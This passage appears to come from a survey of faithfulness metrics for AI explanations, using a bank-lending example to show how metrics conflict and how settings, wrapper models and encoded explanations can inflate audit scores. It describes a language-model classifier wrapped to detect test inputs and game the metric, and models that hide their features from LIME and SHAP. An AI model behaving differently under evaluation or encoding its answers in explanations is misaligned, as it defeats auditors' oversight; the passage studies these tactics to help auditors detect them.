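Shanklin and colleagues also define two metrics as conflicting if, for at least one model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders of faithfulness. Ties don't count. A single case is enough, so the definition doesn't measure how often metrics conflict in practice.

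Their example has four yes-or-no features, all of them present. The model's score is 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each attribution's two highest-ranked features serve as the rationale.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency loss (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
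|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. A has an infidelity of zero because its values are the four measured falls. But keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1 out of 20, because feature 1 adds much more when at least two other features are present. C's values predict changes in the score poorly, but removing its top two features lowers the score more than removing either of the other pairs in the table.

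The calculation involves no sampling or noise, and the model isn't strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. Shanklin and colleagues chose the three attributions to produce this result, and B and C badly understate feature 1. But the loan model produced the same kind of conflict between two standard methods, Shapley values and occlusion.

### Bad metrics, an unfinished definition or measurement error

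Seth and Sankarapu treat the disagreement as a failure of the field, because when every study uses its own metrics, nobody can compare the results, and researchers can adjust the settings until their method looks good. They want standard benchmarks and a core of metrics that are hard to manipulate, with adaptations for sectors such as healthcare and finance. Dembinsky and colleagues also hope for accepted standards, but think someone should first find out when existing metrics agree and when they contradict each other.

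Shanklin and colleagues argue that no standard could resolve the disagreement by finding the one correct metric. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. "Missed payments" is not definite, because it could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payments or that they were enough for a refusal. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first bank would refuse the applicant even without the missed payments, so the first reading is false. It would also refuse someone whose only problem was missed payments, so the second is true. An attribution is equally ambiguous, because its numbers could be forecasts, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top few features.

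Others had come close to this position. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph models, argued that no single measure of faithfulness works for all datasets and explanations, and Barr and colleagues suggested that the right metric may depend on the application. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark that covers cascading failures in power grids, is a clear example. An explanation there is the set of lines that tripped. The benchmark measures only necessity, by removing those lines and running the model again. It drops the sufficiency test, which would keep only those lines, because a few tripped lines do not form a power grid.

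Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight metrics share one idea of faithfulness and differ only in the claim they test, but that shared idea is partly a result of their selection rule, which admits only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the steps inside the network would reject that idea, and none of the eight metrics would satisfy them. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, but even there the disagreement about what faithfulness means may be deeper than this sample shows.

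Measurement error is a more ordinary explanation. Two metrics can test the same claim and still disagree because one measures it badly. *GInX-Eval* (2023) repeats the criticism that removal tests favour items that are far from the reference value, whatever their importance to the model. Tomsett and colleagues think something similar helped the edge detector, which gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour. Replacing those areas with the average colour destroys little information. Changing all the pixels along an edge to one colour doesn't remove the edge, so a map that correctly highlights edges can fail the most-relevant-first test.

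### Evidence that separates the explanations

If measurement error causes the disagreement, better measurement should reduce it, and to some extent it does. With the more realistic filling in Rong and colleagues' ROAD, the rankings from most-important-first and least-important-first removal agreed much better. Crude replacement therefore probably caused part of the reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found between those two orders.

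In Tomsett and colleagues' results, changing the claim being tested reduced agreement between metrics more than changing the replacement colour, though the comparison is rough. Two versions of the most-relevant-first test that differed only in replacement colour had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77. Correlations between the most-relevant-first test and the single-pixel test, which belongs to the correspondence family, were between 0.00 and 0.34. Noise may explain some of this gap, because altering one pixel has a tiny effect on the output. The two colour versions also delete the same pixels, so they should agree fairly well.

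The four-feature example has no measurement error, so better measurement can't help. We can only choose between A, B and C by deciding what the explanation is supposed to mean. Exact examples like this one are the best evidence for the view that the definition of faithfulness is incomplete, and *PowerGraph* shows that a practical setting can sometimes complete it.

A metric is defective, rather than just different from other metrics, if it doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. PGI's behaviour in the shuffling experiment looks like a defect, at least with the noise Barr and colleagues used, because moving explanations to the wrong cases makes them less faithful under any definition of faithfulness.

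Azzolin and colleagues found a more general defect in necessity metrics, the graph versions of comprehensiveness. Their example is a chain of nodes and a model that labels the first node using only its immediate neighbour. A good explanation includes only the link between those two nodes, while a bad one includes every link in the chain. The usual tests delete every link in the explanation, which cuts off the first node in both cases, so both explanations get the same score. Deleting a random share of those links has the same problem, because the important link is equally likely to be deleted however many irrelevant links the explanation includes.

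Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of links, set in proportion to the average graph size in the dataset. Padding then lowers the score, because each deletion is less likely to hit a link that matters. When they expanded GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of links to the top 90%, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while the older random-deletion score rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

A bank could name every field on the application form in its explanation and get a perfect sufficiency score, since keeping the whole input leaves the output unchanged. A defender of the older metrics could say that a padded explanation like this claims only that the output depends on something in the list, which is true but useless.

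A follow-up by Azzolin et al. (2026), *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, found that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect explanations that have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. These are worse than padded explanations because no choice of claim would make them faithful.

All three causes are therefore real, and standardisation would help with two of them. A standard could set the replacement values and sample sizes, and exclude metrics that fail tests like shuffling and padding. But "the refusal depended on this" and "this was enough for a refusal" would still be different claims, so a sensible standard would have to specify the claim first and then the metric.

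### Why an open choice helps whoever makes it

Suppose the bank would rather not draw attention to feature 1 in the four-feature example, although removing it alone lowers the score by 12. The bank can send attribution C, whose top two features are 3 and 4, and report that its comprehensiveness is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comprehensiveness is a published metric, and the bank has calculated it correctly.

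Having many metrics to choose from also makes it more likely that a poor explanation will pass by luck. Suppose such an explanation has a 10% chance of passing any one metric. That is its chance of passing if the auditor names the metric in advance. If the bank can try 18 independent metrics, one for each group that is meant to measure fidelity directly, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The true figure would be lower because real metrics overlap and many don't suit a given type of explanation, but the weaker the correlation between metrics, the closer the chance gets to 85%.

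Tomsett et al. and Dembinsky et al. both recommend using several metrics. That is good advice for developers who want to understand their own model, but in an audit, using several metrics gives the bank more results to pick from unless it has to disclose all of them.

Azzolin and colleagues warn that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score without knowing which changes the test made and how it measured their effect, and that banks certifying their own explanations should not be able to withhold this information. Shanklin and colleagues also ask for a justification of each choice, and try this out on US credit-refusal notices. But disclosure doesn't show when the bank chose its metric. A bank could run every metric, keep the best result, and then write a justification for testing the claim which that metric tests. A "reason" can reasonably mean either something the decision depended on or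 something that was enough for it, so the auditor would have trouble telling that justification from an honest one.

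## How far can the choice of settings change the result?

An auditor could stop the bank from picking whichever metric favors it by naming one in advance, such as infidelity. The bank would still have to choose the metric's settings, including how many facts to remove at a time. In the loan model, that number alone determines which attribution scores best.

With one fact removed at a time, occlusion (0, 0 and 0.30) beat the Shapley values (0.30, 0.30 and 0.20) by an infidelity of 0 to about 0.063. Removing two at a time reverses the result:

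| Facts removed | Actual fall | Shapley forecast | Squared error | Occlusion forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and debt | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Payments and job | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Debt and job | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Infidelity (average)** | | | **0.040** | | **0.213** |

A bank could also mix single and double removals. The Shapley values win once doubles make up more than about 27% of the mix.

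Sarpong and Commey describe the attribution with the lowest infidelity as a least-squares fit to the changes that the perturbations produce. The best fit may not be a sensible explanation. For double removals, an attribution of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1 has zero infidelity, but the −0.1 implies that the short job history slightly helped the applicant. At this bank, a short job history never lowers anyone's refusal score.

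### What the user has to decide

Deletion tests on images involve even more choices. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes one called "pixel flipping". The user chooses how many pixels to remove per step and can pick from five built-in replacements: mean, random, uniform, black or white. The user also decides whether to ignore the signs of the attributions, whether to rescale them, and whether to track the model's probabilities or the raw scores behind them. These options give 40 combinations for each step size.

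The default settings are not always suitable. By default, Quantus replaces one pixel at a time with black. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) point out in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that this may change very little in an image with a black background. Researchers also have good reasons to depart from the defaults. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) switches one of the toolkit's other metrics from scattered pixels to patches, and presents the scores as valid only for that procedure. An auditor therefore can't treat unusual settings as a sign of cheating.

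### Searching for a better score

Wickstrøm and colleagues chose settings as an attacker would. They collected settings common in published research, so that none would look suspicious, and searched them for the one that gave the result they wanted.

The experiment varied three settings. The step size was 14, 28 or 56 pixels for small images and 112, 224 or 448 for large ones. The pixel replacement was Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur. The attributions were either normalised first or left as they were. Together these settings give 18 combinations, few enough to try them all.

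The first kind of search, intra-manipulation, looks for the setting a, from the allowed list A, that gives the best score F to one method's explanation e:

maximise F(e, a) over all a in A

The second kind, inter-manipulation, tries to make method m look good and its rivals look bad:

maximise F(eₘ, a) − (sum of F for the rival methods) over all a in A

The experiments scored explanations by deletion area, where lower is better. They compared gradient saliency with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. In the tests, a small network called LeNet classified 1,000 handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,000 images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and 500 chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), and a larger network, ResNet-18, classified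 100 ImageNet photographs.

On MNIST, changing only the replacement changed which explanation method ranked first. With uniform noise, Saliency came first with 20.23, followed by KernelSHAP with 23.94 and LRP with 25.19. With blur, LRP came first with 19.31, followed by Saliency with 22.96 and KernelSHAP with 24.87.

The full inter-manipulation search produced these winners:

| Dataset | Original settings | Search favouring LRP | Search favouring Saliency | Search favouring KernelSHAP |
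|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

Any of the three methods could rank first on the X-rays, depending on the settings, but some margins were tiny. Saliency beat KernelSHAP in one search, with an area of 19.61 against 19.99 (lower is better), and lost in another, with 19.95 against 19.55. These scores have no confidence intervals, and a different sample of 500 X-rays might reverse either result. LRP's fall from first place to last is more convincing, because its area in those two searches was about a third larger than the winner's.

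Saliency stayed in first place in every search on FashionMNIST and ImageNet. But the search favouring KernelSHAP on ImageNet cut Saliency's lead from 3% to 0.6%, which would make the comparison look like a tie.

### How much of the gain is arithmetic?

The improvements from intra-manipulation look much larger, though part of the difference probably comes from how the areas were calculated. LRP's area on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86, and Saliency's area on the X-rays fell from 23.28 to 4.23.

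The example curves on the conference poster by Wickstrøm and colleagues have a vertical axis from 0 to 1, so their average height can't exceed 1. An area of 25 must therefore be a total that wasn't divided by the number of steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time produces 28 points on the curve, with 27 intervals between them. Removing 56 at a time produces 14 points and 13 intervals, which roughly halves the area even if the curve has the same shape.

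The published MNIST scores fit this explanation closely. Dividing three sets of them by the number of intervals gives almost identical average heights. The step sizes in the first and last rows are inferred from the scores:

| Published result | Pixels per step | Intervals | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search favouring Saliency | 14 | 55 | 51.41 → 0.93 | 41.57 → 0.76 | 49.25 → 0.90 |
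| Original settings | 28 | 27 | 25.19 → 0.93 | 20.23 → 0.75 | 23.94 → 0.89 |
| Search favouring KernelSHAP | 56 | 13 | 12.07 → 0.93 | 9.72 → 0.75 | 11.53 → 0.89 |

On this reading, neither search changed anything important. Saliency's lead over KernelSHAP grew from 3.71 to 7.68 in the first row because the curve had twice as many steps.

An undivided area is smallest when the steps are largest, so LRP's 7.86 almost certainly came from 56-pixel steps. Those larger steps alone would reduce 25.20 to about 12.1, and the change of replacement would account for the rest. LRP's average height fell from 0.93 to about 0.60, a fall of 35% instead of the apparent 69%. The explanation was the same throughout, so even this smaller fall doesn't mean that it got better. A more destructive kind of noise lowers the model's confidence whichever pixels it replaces.

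The changes in ranking are firmer evidence. All three methods have the same number of steps within each comparison, so dividing by that number can't change their order.

In an audit, though, a bank could still exploit the step size. If it reports one area for one explanation, it could halve that area by doubling the step size, and an auditor who didn't know the number of steps would mistake the change for a large improvement. Møller and colleagues divide the area by the number of features, which removes this loophole.

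### Why the replacement matters so much

Suppose a model's output is 3 times its first feature plus its second feature, and the features have the values 1 and 10. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 10, so the second looks more important. But if we instead add the same amount of noise to each feature, the noise in the first changes the output three times as much, so the first looks more important.

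*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. When zeros replace the removed features, methods that take the features' values into account, such as occlusion and gradient times input, get the best possible deletion score. With added uniform noise, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad get the best possible score. This may help explain why Saliency beat LRP on MNIST with uniform noise and lost to it with blur, although LeNet isn't linear.

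They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using 11 replacements. The deletion rankings depended heavily on the replacement. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. They argue that insertion mainly gives high scores to maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. The stability of the insertion rankings therefore isn't good evidence of faithfulness.

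An earlier study, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024), compared 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs. The set-ups combined five ways of replacing removed pieces of the image, four ways of dividing it (from 25 pieces to 5,000) and two ResNet-50 networks with different training. They produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods when the most influential pieces were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first. Blücher and colleagues concluded that an adversary could, in principle, make a case for any method by choosing the set-up in which that method did best.

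One replacement fills the gaps with content from a random training image, and another uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill them with realistic content. When the most influential pieces were removed first, Integrated Gradients ranked first among three of the methods with the random images and last with the diffusion model.

To see which choices mattered most, Blücher and colleagues removed pieces in random order and measured the model's average confidence in its original answer. The choice of replacement typically shifted this average by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of pieces, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the pieces.

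The same average explains much of the disagreement between the two removal orders. Suppose a harsh replacement makes the average 0.1. When the most influential pieces go first, even a perfect explanation can lower the area by only 0.1 compared with random removal, which leaves little room to separate good explanations from bad ones. When the least influential pieces go first, a perfect explanation can raise the area by 0.9. A gentle replacement has the opposite effect.

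Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two tests into a score called the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = area with least influential first − area with most influential first

A random ranking has an average SRG of zero, however harsh the replacement is. Across the 40 set-ups, SRG ranked the methods in only 7 different orders, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's SRG was 0.0005, while the variance of its improvement over a random ranking was 0.0110 when the most influential pieces were removed first and 0.0128 when the least influential were removed first. Picard and colleagues later tried SRG with more methods and replacements and found that it didn't entirely remove the disagreement.

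SRG also doesn't determine what an explanation should mean. In the loan model, the Shapley values get an SRG of +0.067 and occlusion gets −0.067. That score would make occlusion worse than random, even though occlusion measures the effect of single removals exactly.

Some differences between methods persist when the settings change. Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47 when their calculation used the same replacement as the test, and 0.40 with the worst mismatch tested. Both scores were higher than LRP's 0.35. But matching the test still raises the score enough to tempt someone to optimise an explanation for a known metric.

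### A random explanation as a reference point

A medical example shows how misleading a score can be without a random ranking for comparison. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared attribution methods for a breast MRI classifier on 116 test scans, using four ways of removing patches. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and the fourth, attention masking, made the network ignore the patch.

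First place moved between two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, depending on the replacement. Their confidence intervals overlapped every time, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. The comparison with a random ranking is more informative:

| Ranking of patches | Deletion area, black replacement | Deletion area, attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
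| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

Every method scored within 0.01 of random with black replacement, but Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM were both clearly better than random with attention masking. Yet the random ranking's raw score with black replacement was 0.355, which is better than HiResCAM's 0.417 with attention masking (lower is better). A company that used black replacement could therefore make a meaningless explanation look more faithful than the informative explanation of a competitor that used attention masking.

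The classifier was only 57% accurate and the experiment covered one task, so the exact gaps may not apply elsewhere. Attention masking also works only for transformers, networks in which patches influence one another through "attention".

More realistic replacements can also produce misleading scores. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow, but if an image generator replaces that snow with more snow, the classifier stays confident and the explanation gets a bad score. They instead build a replacement image that produces no signal in the network's second-to-last layer. This removed information more effectively while staying closer to the training data, but it requires access to the inside of the network. In an audit, the replacement used to test the bank's model would also depend on that model.

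### Ranking the methods across every setting

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a defence called Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the methods under every allowed setting and averages the results, so that nobody can report only the most favourable one:

Mean Resilience Rank = average over all settings of (method's rank ÷ number of methods)

When methods are ranked by deletion area, the best one under each setting gets rank 0, so a lower average rank is better. *Learn to Rank* (2026) more simply averages the scores themselves over black, mean and blurred replacements. Averaging ranks prevents a setting with unusually large scores from dominating the result.

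Across all four datasets, LRP had a Mean Resilience Rank of 0.29 ± 0.14, KernelSHAP had 0.31 ± 0.31 and Saliency had 0.41 ± 0.30. The difference between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than the variation between settings. Some of the published figures also can't be right. For example, LRP's 0.33 ± 0.00 on FashionMNIST would mean that it came second under every setting, but it came last under the original one. These numbers illustrate how the procedure works, but they are poor evidence that LRP is the most faithful method.

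The procedure also requires a lot of computation. Testing three methods under all 18 settings takes about 14,000 runs of the model for a single ImageNet photograph, not counting the work of producing the explanations. The result is a rank, so it depends on which explanations are compared. A bank defending one explanation would need to compare it with others and could choose weak ones.

On their poster, Wickstrøm and colleagues write that ranking removes the possibility of manipulation. In their paper, they are more cautious and warn that a badly chosen list of settings could make the problem worse. In the MNIST results, for example, if the list contains uniform noise and one strength of blur, Saliency ranks 0 and 1, while LRP ranks 2 and 0. Saliency then wins with the lower average, 0.5 against 1.

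Now suppose the bank adds two more blur strengths, and both give the same ranking as the first. Saliency's average rises to 0.75 and LRP's falls to 0.5, so LRP wins. Every setting on the longer list is defensible, and the bank has reported all of them. The auditor can rely on the ranking only if someone other than the bank sets the list before anyone sees the scores.

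## Can an unfaithful explanation score well?

Even if an auditor chooses the metric and every setting in advance, the bank still supplies the model. If that model responds differently to the metric's altered inputs than to ordinary ones, almost any explanation can get a high score.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) measured how much comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can be inflated. The title refers to the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. The researchers trained text classifiers based on BERT, a language model, and took the 10% of words with the highest attributions as the rationale for each prediction. They then put a wrapper around each classifier. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier, but when it recognises a fragment created by the metrics, it returns a confidence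 that improves the score.

On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) stayed at 92.4 and the rationales stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose for every attribution method:

| How the rationale was chosen | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (the network's own word weights) | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
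| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, words picked at random scored higher than LIME's words did without the wrapper, even though the random choice did not depend on the classifier.

The published scores for random rationales are identical for film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so one set is probably a copying error. The finding doesn't depend on that set, because scores for random rationales also rose from 0.10 to 0.75 on a reading-comprehension dataset. The wrapper also lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points on two of the five datasets, presumably because it sometimes misclassified a complete text as a fragment.

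### Why the two metrics allow this

A review with nine-tenths of its words missing doesn't look like anything a person would write, and a review without its most telling words has gaps that a program can learn to spot. Hsia and colleagues trained a program to tell these cases apart, and on film reviews it was right between 85% and 94% of the time. Comprehensiveness makes sense only if the model handles fragments and full reviews the same way.

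The original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average after the rationale was removed, and the wrapper reduced that to 1.6%. Sufficiency had less room to improve than comprehensiveness, because the classifier was already 85.8% confident when it saw only the rationale. On average, comprehensiveness on film reviews rose by 0.59 and sufficiency improved by 0.05.

The two scores also have a joint limit. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and with that sign the sum is:

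[f(x) − f(x without R)] + [f(R alone) − f(x)] = f(R alone) − f(x without R)

The model's confidence on the full review cancels out of the sum, leaving the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the model gives the label a probability of 1 when it sees the rationale alone and 0 when the rationale is missing. On BoolQ, the wrapper raised the sum for LIME from 0.16 to 1.00. No combination of dataset and method exceeded 0.37 without the wrapper, so a sum close to 1 should make an auditor suspicious, though a smaller manipulation wouldn't stand out.

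The wrapped classifier is a different model, as a bank could object, and the scores are correct for it because removing the rationale does destroy its confidence. But the explanation is supposed to show why the model classified a particular review as positive, and for complete reviews the unchanged original classifier still makes that decision. The higher score reflects behaviour that only the person running the metric will see.

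### When the explanation is a code

Suppose a bank's explanations highlight the applicant's first name for every approval and the surname for every refusal. Anyone who knows this pattern can recover the decision from the explanation, even though neither name influenced the decision. This is label encoding, in which the choice of features signals the predicted class without showing what produced it.

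Encoding can happen without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined methods that jointly train one network to select features and another to predict the answer from them. One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel out of 784. One pixel's value can't contain that much information about a digit. The selecting network had already classified the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

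Retraining a model on the selected pixels, in the style of ROAR, doesn't expose the problem, because the new model can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues therefore built EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on inputs where each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the positions of the visible features are unrelated to the answer during training, the evaluator has no code to learn. The explanation's score is the evaluator's accuracy on the features it selects. On L2X's single pixels, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, close to the rate for random guessing among ten digits. REAL-X, their own explanation method, also trains its predictor on randomly hidden features, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X.

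EVAL-X detects codes made of meaningless features, but Hsia and colleagues evaded it with meaningful ones. They used nothing from the classifier except its prediction for each film review, and picked the words in that review most typical of the predicted label. With ten such words, EVAL-X reached an accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the full model on complete reviews.

Jethani and colleagues expected encoding to cause a sharp drop in accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues took to mean a drop of 10% or more. By that standard, EVAL-X would catch one-word explanations, which reached only 61.5% accuracy. Ten-word explanations only just pass, since accuracy varied by about five points between training runs of the evaluator. Twenty-word explanations reached 89.4%, and hundred-word explanations reached 92.4%, practically the same as the full model.

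These words pass because they carry information about the review. "Terrible" suggests a negative review whether or not the classifier used it. EVAL-X tests whether the chosen features predict the outcome, but an auditor wants to know whether the audited model used them. Keeping the evaluator secret offers limited protection, because anyone with the training data can train a similar one. Explanations that Hsia and colleagues tuned on such copies escaped detection at 50 words or more.

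### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a formal definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it chose tells you more about the outcome than the values of those features do:

P(outcome | these values, and the explanation chose these features) ≠ P(outcome | these values)

This has to hold for explanations that actually occur, not just for impossible ones. If the two probabilities are equal, a reader who looks at the chosen features gets all the information the explanation carries.

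One of their examples, which uses three coin flips, can easily be adapted to lending. Half of a bank's applicants are women, half have missed payments and half have high debt, and the three facts are unrelated. The bank judges women by their missed payments and men by their debt. It refuses 90% of applicants who have the relevant problem and 10% of those who don't.

Suppose each explanation shows only the fact that counted in the decision, so women see their payment record and men see their debt. The bank refuses 70% of applicants with missed payments (90% of the women and 50% of the men). But among those whose explanation shows missed payments, it refuses 90%, because they are all women. The choice of fact therefore reveals the applicant's sex, which the fact itself doesn't. The explanation looks reasonable but doesn't show that the bank treats men and women differently.

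EVAL-X can score explanations by the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the actual outcome, where closer to zero is better. The scores below follow directly from the probabilities in the example:

| What the explanation shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's sex and the fact that counted | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the fact that counted | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
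| Missed payments, for everyone | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The applicant's sex, for everyone | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the explanation that reveals everything. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding if the evaluator's probabilities are right. The theorem doesn't cover scores just below the maximum, so it is consistent with the film-review result. In the table, the explanation that hides the applicant's sex comes second, ahead of two that don't encode. If the bank may show only one fact, the encoding explanation has the best score available.

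ROAR does worse on this example. It gives the encoding explanation a perfect score because, once the relevant fact is removed, nothing left helps predict the decision.

STRIPE-X, the remedy that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information that the choice of features adds about the outcome)

With α at 20, the value used in the STRIPE-X experiments, the explanation that hides the applicant's sex falls to last place. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69 in this example, so any lower score indicates encoding. One experiment tested REAL-X on pictures of cats and dogs in which a patch of colour determined which animal counted. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it left out the colour and encoded on every image, even though Jethani and colleagues had designed it to avoid encoding. STRIPE-X detected this,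 as well as encoding in a language model's explanations of its own answers.

STRIPE-X has to estimate both of its terms with trained models. If the estimates are wrong, a large α can penalise an honest explanation, and a small α can let an encoding explanation score well. The guarantee also requires α to be large enough for the explanations being compared, so STRIPE-X with α fixed at 20 may miss slight encoding.

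### Training an explanation to score well

Optimising the explanation itself can raise its score, without modifying the model or using a code. Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce explanations that maximise the insertion area. They tested it on four image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the insertion area minus the deletion area as the score. Their network had the highest average, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532.

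Some of the gain carries over to conditions the network wasn't trained for. When Møller and colleagues trained the network with random noise only, it scored 0.465 on the usual test with zeros and blur, almost the same as the 0.468 it reached after training with all three replacements. The network therefore wasn't just exploiting one particular replacement.

The researchers also measured how much of an image has to be removed before the classifier changes its prediction. On a ResNet-50, removing 16.8% of the image was enough with the optimised ranking, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence that the ranking finds influential pixels, but the metric is closely related to the deletion test, since it also replaces the top-ranked pixels with zeros. The optimised attributions were also the most stable on average when the researchers added small amounts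 of noise to the image, though a stable attribution can still be unfaithful.

Møller and colleagues didn't test metrics that use the size of each attribution, such as infidelity and faithfulness correlation. They explain that their method produces only a ranking, so its numbers aren't meant to predict how far the output will fall. A high insertion area therefore gives an auditor no reason to trust the sizes of the attributions.

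Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) targeted ten metrics at once in *DeepFaith*. For ImageNet, they explained 20,000 images with 14 existing methods, removed near-duplicates, and discarded every explanation that scored below the threshold on even one of the ten metrics. They then trained a network to imitate the remaining explanations. During training, they gradually shifted its goal to maximising the correlation between the attributions of random groups of features and the change in output when those features are removed.

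DeepFaith had the best average rank on ten of twelve tasks and tied for the best on the other two. But the ranking is based on the same ten metrics used to select DeepFaith's training examples, so it can't show whether the gains carry over to other metrics. The comparison also disadvantaged LIME and KernelSHAP by giving them only ten samples for each explanation, when hundreds or thousands are normal. Ten samples aren't enough to determine a linear formula with more than ten coefficients.

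The closest thing to a test on held-out metrics is an experiment in which Guo and colleagues trained the network only to maximise faithfulness correlation. On a set of health records, this version's correlation was 0.748, not far below the full version's 0.788. But its insertion area was 0.360 instead of 0.844, and its deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.442 instead of 0.031. They attribute the weaker results to training difficulties. Even so, on these records a good score on one metric didn't bring good scores on the others.

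They also prove that one explanation can score best on all ten metrics, but the proof assumes that an ideal attribution exists. In this attribution, if removing one group of features changes the output more than removing another, the first group must also have the larger total. The loan model from earlier has no such attribution. Removing the short job history alone lowers the score by 0.3 and removing the high debt alone lowers it by 0, so job history must have the larger attribution. But removing missed payments and debt together lowers the score by 0.8, while removing missed payments and job history together lowers it by only 0.3, so debt must have the larger attribution, which contradicts the first requirement.

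Once trained, DeepFaith also produces explanations without querying the model. This makes it fast, but if the bank later replaced the model, DeepFaith would keep explaining the old one.

### Progress or gaming?

Hsia and colleagues argue that benchmarks are meant to be optimised, so they don't regard optimising a metric as cheating. They give the example of ImageNet, where lowering the error rate required real advances in computer vision. They object that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and EVAL-X can all improve without any advance in explanation. They remain open to better metrics, and point out that data privacy researchers went through several failed definitions before settling on a rigorous one.

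Møller and colleagues defend the areas under the insertion and deletion curves as a target to optimize. The best possible insertion curve keeps the classifier's confidence as high as possible for every number of visible pixels, and many researchers want that trade-off between accuracy and simplicity from an explanation.

Both positions are reasonable, and the cases differ in what the optimisation changes. Møller and colleagues don't change the classifier, so a better score means their ranking has found pixels that influence it more, at least with the replacements they tested. This is real progress on a narrow claim. The wrapper changes how the model responds to the test but not the explanation, so we learn nothing more about the model's decisions.

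An auditor has no reason to reject an explanation just because someone optimised it. But its score on the metric it was trained for is weak evidence, just as a student's mark means less if the student has already seen the exam. A metric that tests a different claim and played no part in the training would be much more informative.

### Defences and how well they work

Several papers show that an organisation can build a model that hides from LIME and SHAP which features it relies on. Other papers present defences that try to recover an accurate explanation from such a model. The three defences below have measured results, but none has been tested against an inflated comprehensiveness or insertion score.

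Carmichael and Scheirer look for decisions that differ from the model's decisions on similar cases. The auditor collects realistic cases and records the model's decisions on them. For each altered case that LIME or SHAP generates, a program finds the most similar realistic cases and checks whether the model decided them the same way. If the altered cases look much more anomalous than a fresh set of realistic ones, the model is probably treating them differently. The program can then throw out the anomalous cases and generate new ones until the explanation method has enough.

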